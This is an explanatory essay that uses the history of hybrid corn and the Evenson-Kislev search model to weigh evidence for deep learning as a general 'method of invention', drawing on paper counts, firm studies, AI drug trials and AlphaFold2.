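# Deep learning as an "invention of a method of invention"

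## Hybrid corn and the idea of a method of inventing

A method of invention is a technique that produces many new inventions rather than a single product. In 2018 the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern argued that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, may matter most as such a method, useful to researchers in almost every field. They took the idea from the older case of hybrid corn, which supports a more limited claim. A method of invention can be very valuable, but only where somebody pays to apply it, and making the search for new things cheaper usually helps less than having better things to search through.

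In the older case, farmers in the American Midwest stopped planting corn seed saved from their own fields during the 1930s and began buying hybrid seed every spring. Zvi Griliches, then a doctoral student in economics at the University of Chicago, wanted to know why some states switched so much earlier than others. In his dissertation, *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) called the new seed "an invention of a method of inventing". Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, changed this to "an invention of a new method of innovating", and later economists mostly write "invention of a method of invention". All three phrases mean that breeders had acquired a procedure, which they still had to carry out separately for each corn-growing area.

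### The double cross

Corn bears its pollen in a tassel at the top of the plant and its seed on ears lower down, and wind carries the pollen from plant to plant. A farmer who saved seed from the best ears therefore knew the mother of each kernel but not the father. In 1908 the geneticist George Shull reported a way around this. Repeated self-pollination gave him weak, stunted lines, but crossing two of them restored vigor immediately. Crow (1998) recounts in *90 Years Ago* that the offspring often outyielded the variety Shull had started with.

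The trouble was the price of seed. Hybrid kernels grow on the mother plant, and the mother was one of the stunted inbreds, so there were very few kernels to sell. Edward East, who was running similar experiments in Connecticut, thought the cost would cancel the gain. Donald Jones, working at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, removed the obstacle in 1918 by adding a generation. Curry (2023), in *Breeding confusion*, explains his scheme with four inbred lines, A, B, C and D:

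1. Breeders self-pollinate plants for four or more years, throwing out the poor ones, until each line breeds true.
2. They cross A with B, and C with D. In the field this means planting two lines in neighboring rows and pulling the tassels off one, so that only the other's pollen can reach it. The harvest is small, but this step needs little seed.
3. They cross AB with CD in the same way. AB is already a vigorous hybrid and bears full ears, which makes the resulting seed cheap enough to sell.
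4. Farmers plant the ABCD seed. If they save grain from that crop and sow it the next year, the genes reshuffle and the yield drops.

Choosing the four lines was the laborious part, because breeders could tell little from a weak inbred about how its offspring would perform. Twenty lines can be combined into 190 single crosses and close to 15,000 double crosses (Berlan and Lewontin, 1986, *The political economy of hybrid corn*), too many to test them all. Merle Jenkins of the US Department of Agriculture found that he could predict the yield of ABCD by averaging the yields of AC, AD, BC and BD, the four single crosses that are not its parents. The average is a fair estimate because every ABCD plant gets half its genes from A or B and half from C or D. Breeders could therefore test the 190 single crosses and estimate the yields of the double crosses.

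### Why Alabama waited

Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of hybrids in 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here *P* is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling at which that percentage settles, *b* is the speed of the change, and *a* sets its position in time. This reduced each district's history to a starting date, a speed and a ceiling, whose causes he could then study separately. He defined the starting date as the year hybrids reached 10 percent of the acreage. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not until after 1948.

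For most of that time, nobody had bred a good hybrid for southern farmers to buy, so the delay was not mainly due to their caution. A hybrid suits a particular length of growing season, so Corn Belt varieties could be grown farther east or west much more readily than farther north or south, and the Southeast had insects and diseases of its own. Seed producers went first where they expected the most profit, which in practice meant the areas where corn was grown most densely. The rank correlation between market density and date of entry was 0.7, and 0.9 with the Southeast left out. Public money shifted the order somewhat. The Minnesota and Wisconsin experiment stations started early and did more than the size of their states' corn crops would predict, while most southern stations produced little of use before the mid-1940s.

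Profit also determined how fast farmers adopted hybrid seed once it was available. Griliches estimated that hybrids raised yields by roughly 15 to 20 percent nearly everywhere, which meant a larger gain in bushels per acre on land that already yielded well. Iowa's corn went from 6 percent hybrid in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940. On the dry western edges of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share leveled off at 30 to 60 percent because the seed did not repay its cost on the poorer land.

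So the method produced benefits only after local investment in using it. Jones made his discovery in Connecticut, and the seed business grew up in Iowa and Illinois. The pattern held outside the United States too. *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (Evenson and Kislev, 2005) reports that farmers in West Africa got hybrid corn some 70 years after farmers in Iowa. Rice breeding is just as local. Only 6 percent of the rice varieties that national programs crossed themselves were later released in a second country.

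### Did the seed win on merit?

Griliches treated the 15 to 20 percent advantage as a fact from the beginning. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, went back to the field trials and found that hybrids beat ordinary corn in Iowa by only 9.3 percent on average between 1926 and 1933, or less than four bushels an acre on a typical farm. Hybrid seed cost $6 a bushel in the Depression, and corn sold for as little as 32 cents. Sutch assumes that a bushel of seed planted two acres, so the seed cost $3 an acre, and at that corn price a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to recover the money.

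If the seed wasn't profitable, Sutch suggests that salesmanship and drought may explain why early buyers chose it. Henry A. Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company, later called Pioneer, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933. He kept his financial interest in the company and devoted the department's 1936 yearbook to plant and animal breeding. Pioneer's salesmen offered farmers free seed for half their land in return for half of the extra crop. Hybrids withstood the droughts of 1934 and 1936 far better than other corn, and in 1937 the hybrid share of Iowa's corn rose by 21 percentage points.

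But the break-even calculation depends heavily on how many acres a bushel of seed sowed. Berlan and Lewontin, critics of hybrid corn, put it at seven acres at the time. The seed would then have cost about 86 cents an acre and paid for itself with fewer than three extra bushels, which even the early hybrids delivered. Sutch himself notes that denser planting had to wait until tractors replaced horses, so seven acres is the likelier figure for the early 1930s. His case for the drought's role is stronger. Crow, a geneticist who ranked hybrid corn among his field's greatest triumphs, also thought drought resistance was possibly the main reason for the rapid switch. In *H. A. Wallace and the Development of Hybrid Corn*, Brown credits Wallace more than anyone else with bringing hybrids to farmers, but argues that their advantages would eventually have won over even conservative growers.

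One of Sutch's findings strengthens the idea of a method of invention. By 1937–39, the hybrids' lead in the Iowa trials had grown from 9 percent to 16 percent. Later researchers planted 41 of Pioneer's popular varieties, released between 1934 and 1989, side by side and found that yield rose by 1.16 bushels an acre for each year of release. The hybrids farmers bought in 1936 were a modest product, but the breeding procedure kept producing better ones for half a century.

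Jean-Pierre Berlan, an economist, and Richard Lewontin, a geneticist, make a more basic objection. They argue that hybrids won because farmers could not replant them without losing yield. Suppose a field that yields 40 bushels an acre from fresh hybrid seed yields 20 percent less from second-generation seed. The farmer loses 8 bushels an acre. One bushel of seed plants seven acres, so the total loss is 56 bushels, and a farmer already using hybrids would rationally pay up to 56 times the price of grain for fresh seed. Breeders could instead have improved ordinary corn by mass selection, saving seed from the best plants year after year, and farmers could then have saved their own seed. Berlan and Lewontin argue that public research dropped this alternative in the early 1920s without a fair trial, partly at Wallace's urging, and that after 15 years of work the hybrids were still less than 10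 percent ahead.

Defenders of hybrids reply that selection had already been tried. Crow writes that selecting ordinary corn for yield was proving ineffective in the Corn Belt before hybrids arrived. He also borrows an argument from the statistician R. A. Fisher for expecting the hybrid method to do better: a breeder with thousands of inbred lines can find one outstanding combination and reproduce it at will, whereas open pollination breaks it up every season. Crow also cites an experiment by W. A. Russell, who grew preserved hybrid seed dating from 1930 to 1970 under the same conditions and attributed at least 60 percent of the improvement to genetics. This experiment is good evidence against crediting the whole rise in yields to fertilizer (wheat and cotton yields climbed in the same years, as Sutch observes). But it does not answer Berlan and Lewontin, who accept that breeding worked but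 deny that it had to be hybrid breeding.

The evidence on that narrower question is mixed. *Open-Pollinated vs. Hybrid Maize Cultivars* (2011), a review of American corn breeding, finds that well-designed selection programs have raised yields about as fast per year as commercial hybrid breeding. The yield of one Nebraska variety, Hays Golden, rose 40 percent. Today's hybrids often outyield ordinary varieties by 50 to 100 percent, but few breeders worked on the ordinary varieties for most of the century. The early selection trials seem to have failed because of poor field technique, and breeders didn't work out the better designs until decades later. So a rival method existed, but probably no one in 1920 knew how to make it work.

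Control of the seed still helps explain where companies invested. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* (Curry, 2022) describes how critics such as the sociologist Jack Kloppenburg made hybrid corn the standard example of companies taking over a resource that farmers had once reproduced for themselves. Control of data raises the same worry in deep learning. But the motive of control was not enough to make hybrids succeed. Seed companies had the same motive in wheat, which mostly pollinates itself and is hard to cross on a commercial scale, and Curry reports that after some sixty years of effort hybrids covered about 0.2 percent of the world's wheat acreage.

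### Research as search

Why should a method of this kind raise the output of research, and by how much? In 1976 Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev proposed treating research as a search. Each trial draws a candidate at random, say a new variety with economic value x, and the researcher keeps the best one found. In their basic version the values follow an exponential distribution, with density λe^−λ(x−θ) for x above θ. The floor, θ, is the lowest value a candidate can have, and 1/λ is the average amount by which candidates exceed it. Most candidates are mediocre and a few are very good. The expected value of the best of n draws is then

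θ + (1/λ)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The second draw adds half as much as the first, and the hundredth adds one hundredth as much. With θ = 0 and 1/λ = 1, a hundred draws give an expected best of about 5.2. If the cost of a trial falls a hundredfold, the same budget buys 10,000 draws, and the expected best rises to about 9.8, less than double. If the researcher instead stays at 100 draws but finds a pool in which 1/λ is 2, the expected best is about 10.4, so doubling the quality of the pool helps more than cutting the cost of a trial a hundredfold.

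The assumption of a fixed budget follows from how a breeder should decide when to stop. The breeder should stop when one more trial costs as much as it is likely to earn. If a unit of x is worth V across a region and each trial costs c, the stopping point is close to n = V/(λc). When c falls a hundredfold, n rises a hundredfold and total spending stays the same. The formula also provides another way to derive the pattern in Griliches's map, since a region with twice as much corn to improve justifies twice as many trials.

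Evenson and Kislev call an improvement in the pool "recharge". Plant breeders recharge the pool by collecting wild relatives and old farm varieties and crossing them into parent lines that other breeders can use. Evenson and Kislev looked for the effect of recharge in the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops through poorer countries from the 1960s on. International research centers employed under 5 percent of the crop scientists involved, yet 36 percent of the new varieties came from crosses made at the centers, and another 20 percent had a parent from such a cross. These figures don't account for differences in the varieties' value, but the centers' share of new varieties was much larger than their share of scientists.

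In these terms, Jenkins's averaging method made search cheaper, and a promising inbred line from another state was a form of recharge. The double cross let breeders reproduce the best result they found, which the model assumes they can do. A field of ordinary corn performs like the average of its plants, whereas a hybrid performs close to the best draw on every acre.

The value of extra draws depends on the shape of the distribution. It falls off even sooner when candidates have a natural upper limit, but is much greater when rare candidates are enormously better than the rest. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a hundredfold increase in draws raises the expected best about tenfold. Whether testing many more candidates transforms a field therefore depends on how its best discoveries compare with its ordinary ones, and that can differ between fields such as corn breeding and drug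 discovery.

### General purpose technologies

Economists use a separate term, "general purpose technology", for technologies that reshape whole economies. To qualify, a technology must be used in many sectors, keep improving, and prompt further innovation where it is used. The electric motor is the usual example. It went into factories, streetcars, elevators and refrigerators, and over the decades it became smaller, cheaper and more efficient. It also led to new factory layouts. A steam engine had driven all the machines in a building through overhead shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order the work was done.

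Hybrid corn fails the first criterion for a general purpose technology. Crossing inbred lines works well in corn and some other crops, but it barely works in wheat and has no use in chemistry. The electric motor meets all three criteria, but it is mainly used to drive machinery and only incidentally to make discoveries. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern argued that deep learning could be both a general purpose technology and a method of invention.

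## Why deep learning was said to be a general method of invention

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) first made this argument in a working paper, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, and published it a year later as a book chapter of the same title (2019). It has four premises:

1. Many kinds of research depend on prediction or classification. Chemists have to guess which molecules will act on a disease before they make any of them, and biologists have to pick the few genes that matter out of thousands.
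2. Deep learning makes prediction and classification cheaper and more accurate.
3. It also opens up problems that researchers could not study before.
4. It does all this in many unrelated fields.

If only the first two premises held, deep learning would be just a good research tool. New laboratory materials in the drug industry also make existing work cheaper or better, but Cockburn and colleagues don't count them as methods of invention. The third premise makes deep learning a method of invention, and the fourth makes it a general one. In Evenson and Kislev's search model, the second premise means cheaper trials and the third means better pools to search, which usually help more.

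The second premise depends on how neural networks learn. Older research software mostly followed fixed instructions that a programmer had written. A neural network uses adjustable weights to turn inputs into outputs, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and changes the weights to reduce the error. From the 1980s until the mid-2000s, adding layers or data did little to improve these networks. New training methods changed this, and accuracy rose as data sets grew. Researchers could then start from a large, messy collection of data instead of a small, carefully prepared one.

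For the third premise, Cockburn and colleagues compare deep learning to the optical lens. Lenses were useful in spectacles, but in microscopes and telescopes they made very small and very distant things visible for the first time, and new fields of science followed. They expect something similar from AI, whose effect on innovation may in time "come to dominate the direct effect" on products and services.

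### Four kinds of technology

Cockburn and colleagues sort technologies by two questions, whether they are general purpose and whether they are methods of invention:

| | Not general purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Not a method of invention | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
| Method of invention | Fixed algorithms, such as those behind functional MRI | Deep learning |

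Industrial robots repeat programmed tasks, often on car assembly lines. Robots that react to their surroundings may spread far beyond factories, but people use them mainly to make and move things. The electric motor would likewise count as a general technology but not as a method of invention. Functional MRI, which maps activity in the living brain, gave neuroscientists a new way of doing research but is no use in metallurgy. Hybrid corn would also count as a method of invention with a narrow range of uses. Cockburn and colleagues think that only a handful of earlier technologies, such as lenses and digital computing, were both general and methods of invention.

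They put deep learning in the last box as a hypothesis. Their stated goal was "to raise a specific possibility", not to predict how AI would affect innovation, and they called their evidence preliminary.

Matthew Mitchell, an economist at the University of Toronto, questioned the hypothesis in a comment printed with the chapter. Machine learning identifies and exploits what has worked, so it might be as useful for imitation as for innovation. For example, news aggregators use it to pick stories for each reader, and some news sites consider the result a breach of their copyright. Cheaper imitation reduces the reward for inventing, which could offset part of the gain from cheaper research.

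### Counting papers and patents

To test the idea, Cockburn and colleagues collected 95,840 AI publications from 1990 to 2015 and 13,615 US patents from 1990 to 2014. They used keywords, and official patent classes for some of the patents, to sort both into three branches of AI. Symbolic systems reason with rules that people write, robotics deals with machines that act on their surroundings, and learning systems, which include deep learning, find patterns in data. If deep learning was becoming a general method, learning papers should have been moving from computer science journals to those of other fields.

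From 2009 that is what happened. The number of AI papers in computer science journals stagnated, while learning papers in other journals more than doubled in seven years and reached just under half of all AI papers. Authors outside the United States wrote most of the early wave. The growth was very uneven across fields, as a comparison of 2004–2006 with 2013–2015 shows:

| Field | Learning papers | Growth | Robotics papers | Growth |
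|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 271 to 970 | 258% | 31 to 139 | 348% |
| Biology | 258 to 600 | 133% | 33 to 65 | 97% |
| Medicine | 231 to 516 | 123% | 69 to 83 | 20% |
| Materials science | 209 to 429 | 105% | 36 to 225 | 525% |
| Chemistry | 325 to 490 | 51% | 24 to 92 | 283% |
| Physics | 343 to 388 | 13% | 52 to 122 | 135% |
| Mathematics | 417 to 414 | −1% | 45 to 80 | 78% |

The robotics figures fit the argument poorly. Robotics was supposed to be the branch that does not change how research works, yet its papers grew faster than learning papers in six of the eleven fields outside computer science. Most of these growth rates start from very small numbers, and learning added far more papers than robotics in neuroscience and chemistry. But in physics, robotics added more papers than learning, 70 compared with 45.

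The keywords may explain some of this. Cockburn and colleagues filed "computer vision" under robotics, and "natural language processing" and "pattern recognition" under symbolic systems. Yet deep learning had its best-known early success in computer vision, at the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had to recognize what was in a photograph. If a materials scientist used a neural network to inspect images of a metal surface but wrote only of "computer vision", the paper would count as robotics. If the same paper also mentioned deep learning, it would probably not count at all, because Cockburn and colleagues dropped papers that combined branches. Both choices make the count of learning papers too low.

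Other keywords have the opposite effect. The learning list includes "decision-making", a common phrase in medicine and economics, and "neural network", which can also mean a network of nerve cells. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, had the same problem with "neural network" in a similar search and concluded that it was confined to neuroscience. Cockburn and colleagues found their largest increase in learning papers, 258 percent, in neuroscience, so that figure is the least reliable in the table.

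The patents don't show a comparable shift. Robotics patents still outnumbered learning patents through 2014, although learning patents picked up in the last few years of that period. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that patents lag behind papers, which is plausible, since an application takes years to become a granted patent. But 77 percent of the AI patents were for computing, 2 percent were medical and less than 1 percent were chemical, so up to 2014 the patents showed little sign that the technology was spreading across industries.

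A bigger problem is that paper counts test only the fourth premise, because they show that people in many fields were using learning systems. Cockburn and colleagues claim support only for the idea of a general purpose technology. A radiology paper about a network that reads scans may describe a product for hospitals, like spectacles, rather than a research tool, like a microscope. Even where the network was a research tool, the count doesn't show whether the research became more productive.

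### Did the method take root in other fields?

Bianchini and colleagues improved on the keyword search by having an algorithm suggest the terms. They trained a model on 197,439 abstracts from computer science, mathematics and statistics. The model places words that occur in similar contexts close together, so they could find the terms closest to "deep learning". They kept 30 of these and searched for them in Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications, which produced 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018. The search was still broad, since the term "deep learning" alone finds only 15,085 of these documents and many of the others concern neural networks that may not have been deep.

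Bianchini and colleagues' most useful measure is the share of deep learning papers in each area that the index also classifies as computer science. In the life sciences and biomedicine, this share fell from about 70 percent in 1990 to about 20 percent in 2018. They attribute the fall to biologists and doctors needing computer scientists to work with them at first, and later using the method on their own. The falling share is better evidence of a general method than a rising count of papers, which could reflect the growth of science as a whole. Deep learning was still a small part of research in 2018, making up 2.6 percent of all papers in technology, 1 percent in the physical sciences and 0.3 percent in the life sciences, though the last share had grown by 47 percent in a year.

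They also looked at whether deep learning affected the content of research, but only in the health sciences. They counted a paper as more novel if its reference list combined journals in a more unusual way. By this measure, papers that used deep learning were less novel than other papers. They received more citations on average, but their citation counts also varied more. Bianchini and colleagues conclude that researchers were mainly using deep learning to cope with the large amount of knowledge in their own specialties, and rarely to connect distant ones.

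That is some evidence against the third premise, but it is not strong. A paper can cite only familiar journals and still solve a problem that nobody could tackle before, and early adopters may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier still judged that deep learning met the conditions for a general method of invention. When they published the work in 2022 as *Artificial intelligence in science*, they used the subtitle to describe the method as "emerging".

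### Do firms that use AI invent more?

Studies of firms address productivity more directly, because economists can compare what companies invent with and without AI. Using a German innovation survey, Rammer, Fernández and Czarnitzki (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Industrial Innovation* that 5.8 percent of firms were using AI in 2019, and that these firms tended to earn more from products that were new to the world. A survey of this kind cannot establish that AI caused the higher earnings, because inventive firms may be quicker to try AI.

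Arenas Díaz, Piva and Vivarelli (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a complement to other innovation activities*, tried to establish whether AI adoption comes before higher research spending. They reasoned that a method of invention makes research more profitable, so firms that adopt it should spend more on research. Among about 800 Spanish manufacturers, those using AI in 2018 were about 10 percentage points more likely to spend on research and development in 2022, after allowing for size, industry, region and several other differences. The effect was mainly on in-house research and among large companies.

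The four-year gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost exactly the same firms used AI in 2018 and 2022. Of the 1,015 firms with data on AI in both years, only 17 started or stopped using it in between. The main regression also does not control for what each firm was already spending on research in 2018. The measure of AI includes automatically guided vehicles, which Cockburn and colleagues would classify separately from deep learning.

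Research spending can also be a misleading test. In Evenson and Kislev's basic model, a better pool of candidates raises total spending, but cheaper trials leave it unchanged. Cheaper trials could therefore make a firm far more productive at research without raising its spending, and the Spanish test would not detect the improvement.

The strongest of these studies, *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026), measures output. It followed 2,600 listed US companies and the 791,040 patents they filed between 2011 and 2021. It used software installation records to identify the year each company first installed an AI product, such as the machine learning library TensorFlow. The first of the 518 adopters did so in 2016. The study compared the change in each adopter's patenting with the change over the same years at companies that had not yet adopted AI. Three years after adoption, the adopters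 were filing about 19 percent more patents than the comparison implied they otherwise would have. Other inventors also cited their patents more often.

The results are harder to explain by better companies choosing AI, because adopters and non-adopters were on similar paths before adoption, and adopters spent less on research on average. The results also held when Acharya and colleagues predicted adoption from each company's hiring links in 2010 with universities strong in AI. Those links predate the commercial boom in AI, so a later change of strategy can't have caused them.

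It is less clear how much of the 19 percent comes from a better way of inventing. The adopters also raised their research budgets and hired more inventors, which alone would produce more patents, though Acharya and colleagues report that output per inventor rose too. A company counts as an adopter if it installs an AI product anywhere, even one that its marketing department uses to forecast sales.

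The findings of the firm studies also differ on who benefits and how. In Spain the link between AI and research spending appeared in large firms, while Acharya and colleagues found no stronger effect in large companies than in small ones. Arenas Díaz and colleagues think AI helps firms deepen their existing work, much as Bianchini and colleagues found in the health sciences. In the American data, patents that built on a company's existing knowledge rose by 17 percent, and patents that moved outside it rose by 21 percent. The second increase is less certain because it was not significant when Acharya and colleagues traced the effect year by year.

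### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

All of this evidence predates the wide use of generative AI, models that produce text, images, code and other content. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI with three earlier technologies. The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces adopted it, but added no further growth once everyone had it. The electric dynamo was a general purpose technology, so its effect on productivity growth lasted longer. The compound microscope was a method of invention and made research more efficient. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

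They considered the case for the dynamo compelling. The technology was clearly improving fast, since the cost of training a model of a given size had halved about every eight months through 2024. Widespread adoption was the hardest part to show. Roughly 7 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, although 40 percent of working-age Americans in a separate survey said they used generative AI.

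Baily and colleagues compare generative AI to the microscope, starting with four ways in which earlier inventions helped research. The telescope improved observation, the computer improved analysis, the printing press made communication easier, and the corporate laboratory was a new way to organize the work. They then match each one with a use of generative AI. It can fill in the damaged parts of a telescope image, detect attitudes in large bodies of text, and draft grant applications. It can also help build "digital twins", computer models that stand in for a physical system, so that a project needs fewer laboratories or test animals.

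These examples show that researchers can use generative AI in many ways, but not that it is a method of invention in the sense that hybrid breeding was. Helping with grant applications, for instance, isn't enough, because a word processor does that too. Baily and colleagues admit that the time spent checking and editing AI drafts might cancel the gain. They also raise a deeper doubt about what such models learn. One team trained a model on moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules, and concluded that it had formed an internal model of the game. Other researchers replied that it had only picked up a large collection of rules of thumb. If the second view is right and applies more widely, such models might predict phenomena well without arriving at the laws behind them.

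Baily and colleagues back up their examples with three indicators of what was actually happening in research:

- **Patents.** Their index of AI-related US patents began to climb in 2018, soon reached a level 50 percent higher and has stayed there since 2019. These are mostly inventions in AI, which is different from inventions made with its help. The rise also ended about three years before ChatGPT appeared.
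- **Prompts.** Scientists make up 0.9 percent of US employment but account for 6.4 percent of the requests people send to Anthropic's model Claude. Nobody asked the users for their occupations, however. The figure comes from matching each request to a list of job tasks and dividing it among the occupations that perform the task, so a student's chemistry homework could count as a chemist's work. Tasks that Baily and colleagues tie directly to scientific discovery made up only 0.9 percent of requests.
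- **Earnings calls.** From 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI within ten words of a term such as "research" or "discover". In one of the two examples they quote, an executive says that AI in biology and the life sciences may take another five years or more.

Of the three, the prompts are the best evidence, because they at least record people using the technology for technical work. None of the three measures how much research a given effort produces. Baily and colleagues cited a study that seemed to measure this in early drafts of their paper. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported that AI had greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. They removed the citation after his institution and prominent researchers in the field questioned whether the work was genuine. A footnote explains the change and adds that credible evidence on the efficiency of research would be "a timely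 contribution".

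## What the method changes in laboratories, data and competition

If deep learning is a general method of invention, laboratories that use it should work differently from those of ten years ago. Cockburn and colleagues expected cheaper search to raise research output and shift budgets from skilled labor to AI. They also feared that scientists would get less specialist training, that fields would lose interest in causes, and that whoever held the most data would gain a lasting lead. By late 2026 there was evidence on each point. There were also signs that researchers were producing ideas faster than they could test them, a problem Cockburn and colleagues had hardly discussed.

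### How a ranking changes the experiments

Cockburn and colleagues open their chapter with Atomwise, a start-up that trained a neural network, AtomNet, to predict which molecules will act on a given protein. AtomNet ranks a large library of molecules so that chemists looking for a drug can test only the top candidates instead of the whole library.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, worked out what such a ranking is worth. In Evenson and Kislev's search model, researchers draw candidates at random, but here they choose the order in which to test them. If a design can include or leave out each of N building blocks, there are 2^N possible designs, which is over a billion when N is 30. A predictive model gives each design a probability of success, q. A success is worth 1 and a test costs c. The best strategy is to start with the highest q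 and work down the list, stopping at the first success or when q falls below c, because a test then costs more than it earns on average.

Suppose a success is worth $1 million, a test costs $20,000, and 10 molecules in a library of 1,000 work. Without a ranking, each molecule has a 1 percent chance of working, which is below the break-even point of 2 percent, so nobody starts testing. A model that puts 8 of the 10 working molecules in its top 100 raises the chance within that group to 8 percent. Testing is now profitable, and chemists can expect to run about a dozen tests to find the first success. A better model that puts the same 8 in its top 20 cuts that to two or three tests. Better prediction can therefore increase or reduce demand for laboratory work, as Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) argued in *Superhuman Science*.

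If better predictions make many new searches worth starting, laboratories run short of testing capacity. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from AI may not appear without heavy investment in testing. They also find that fast tests matter most to a laboratory that runs them one after another, because each result can end the search. Running tests in parallel saves time, but the laboratory pays for some tests that an early success would have made unnecessary.

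### AI-designed drugs in trials

Atomwise described AtomNet in 2015. In 2024 its scientists and their academic partners reported that, for most of 318 protein targets, they had found at least one active molecule after testing a few hundred or fewer. But the company did not choose its first drug candidate, a treatment for autoimmune disease, until 2023. Chemists still have to turn an active molecule into something the body can absorb and tolerate, and doctors then have to test it in patients.

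In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted trial results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate for the industry. Of the 10 that had finished phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 succeeded, which is about average. One likely reason for the difference is that chemists have plenty of data for predicting which molecules are toxic or poorly absorbed, but much less for predicting which proteins cause a disease.

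Results since then have been mixed. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a phase 2 trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, for which AI had suggested both the target and the molecule. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters in those on placebo. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a larger one could easily produce a different result. That year Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels because early signs of benefit had not lasted. No AI-discovered drug had won approval by the end of 2025.

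Investors have put money into AI drug companies ahead of the larger trials. Iambic, an AI drug company, raised $150 million when it went public in October 2026 (Wu, 2026, *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO*). Isomorphic, a sister company of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion during the year, according to Dogum (2026) in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. Although Dogum edits a trade publication that favors the technology, he doubts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

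### Have laboratories replaced people?

Each trial in a search takes a lot of skilled work, so Cockburn and colleagues expected companies to buy AI and hire fewer specialists once prediction made searching inexpensive.

AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, is a good test because it took over a task that had occupied specialists for decades. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often almost as accurately as an experiment. In July 2021, DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions for free.

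Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that biologists kept publishing experimental structures at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold2, including in the leading journals. They used its predictions to speed up the experiments. Turning X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional structure is easier with a similar structure as a starting point, and AlphaFold2 supplies one even for proteins unlike any that biologists have solved. The use of starting points for these proteins rose by 21 percentage points, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026).

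Hill and Stein caution that biologists with permanent jobs may prefer the work they trained for, even if it is no longer the best use of money, and that they may rely on predictions more as the models improve. Computer scientists may already have become less necessary to structural biologists. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) tracks how often the two groups worked together. AlphaFold's effect on these collaborations weakened from 2022 to 2024, probably because easier software let biologists manage on their own.

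Economists have looked for the same substitution in their own field. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used language models to analyze the acknowledgments of 11,718 NBER working papers. The share that thanked a research assistant was 40 percent before ChatGPT and 37 percent after it. Among authors who published in both periods, the drop was three to five percentage points. But whether authors thank an assistant depends on custom as well as on hiring, and outside the series on methods, the decline was not concentrated where authors reported using AI. The methods series changed the most. In 2026 only 2 of its 28 papers thanked an assistant, while 8 reported using AI. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence, and Wallsten picked out the series after looking at all of them.

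Evidence of the expected shift away from skilled labor is hard to find. The American companies that Acharya and colleagues followed hired more inventors after they adopted AI. In the example of the 1,000 molecules, the first good ranking also created work, because it made a new search worthwhile.

### Does research output rise?

AlphaFold2 also makes it possible to test whether predicted structures increased research output. Hill and Stein studied about 570,000 well-documented proteins, of which only 8 percent had an experimental structure before the release. The predictions added little for those proteins but provided new information about the rest. If missing structures had been holding biologists back, the number of papers about proteins without an experimental structure should have grown faster after July 2021. It rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the other group over the whole period,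 and by more than 35 percent by 2024.

Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* describes a typical case. Scientists studying reproduction in zebrafish had identified a key protein but could not determine its structure. They used a prediction to plan further experiments and eventually published the work in *Cell*.

However, the comparison measures only relative growth. It would give the same result if biologists wrote no more papers but moved from familiar proteins to neglected ones. It is therefore strong evidence that AlphaFold2 changed what biologists study, but weaker evidence that they discover more. Hill and Stein also found no increase in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins, though that estimate is imprecise and leaves out tests that companies do not disclose. Hill and Stein suspect that biologists must first learn what these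 proteins do in disease.

The broadest evidence for science as a whole comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study that Google, which sells AI, carried out with Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It combined data from 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini models and a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. That would let someone who works 45 hours a week do about 18 percent more work. Pethokoukis (2026) took up the subject in *AI's Early Impact on Science Productivity* in September 2026, the month the study appeared. He starts from an old worry that a given amount of technological progress now takes more people and money than it used to.

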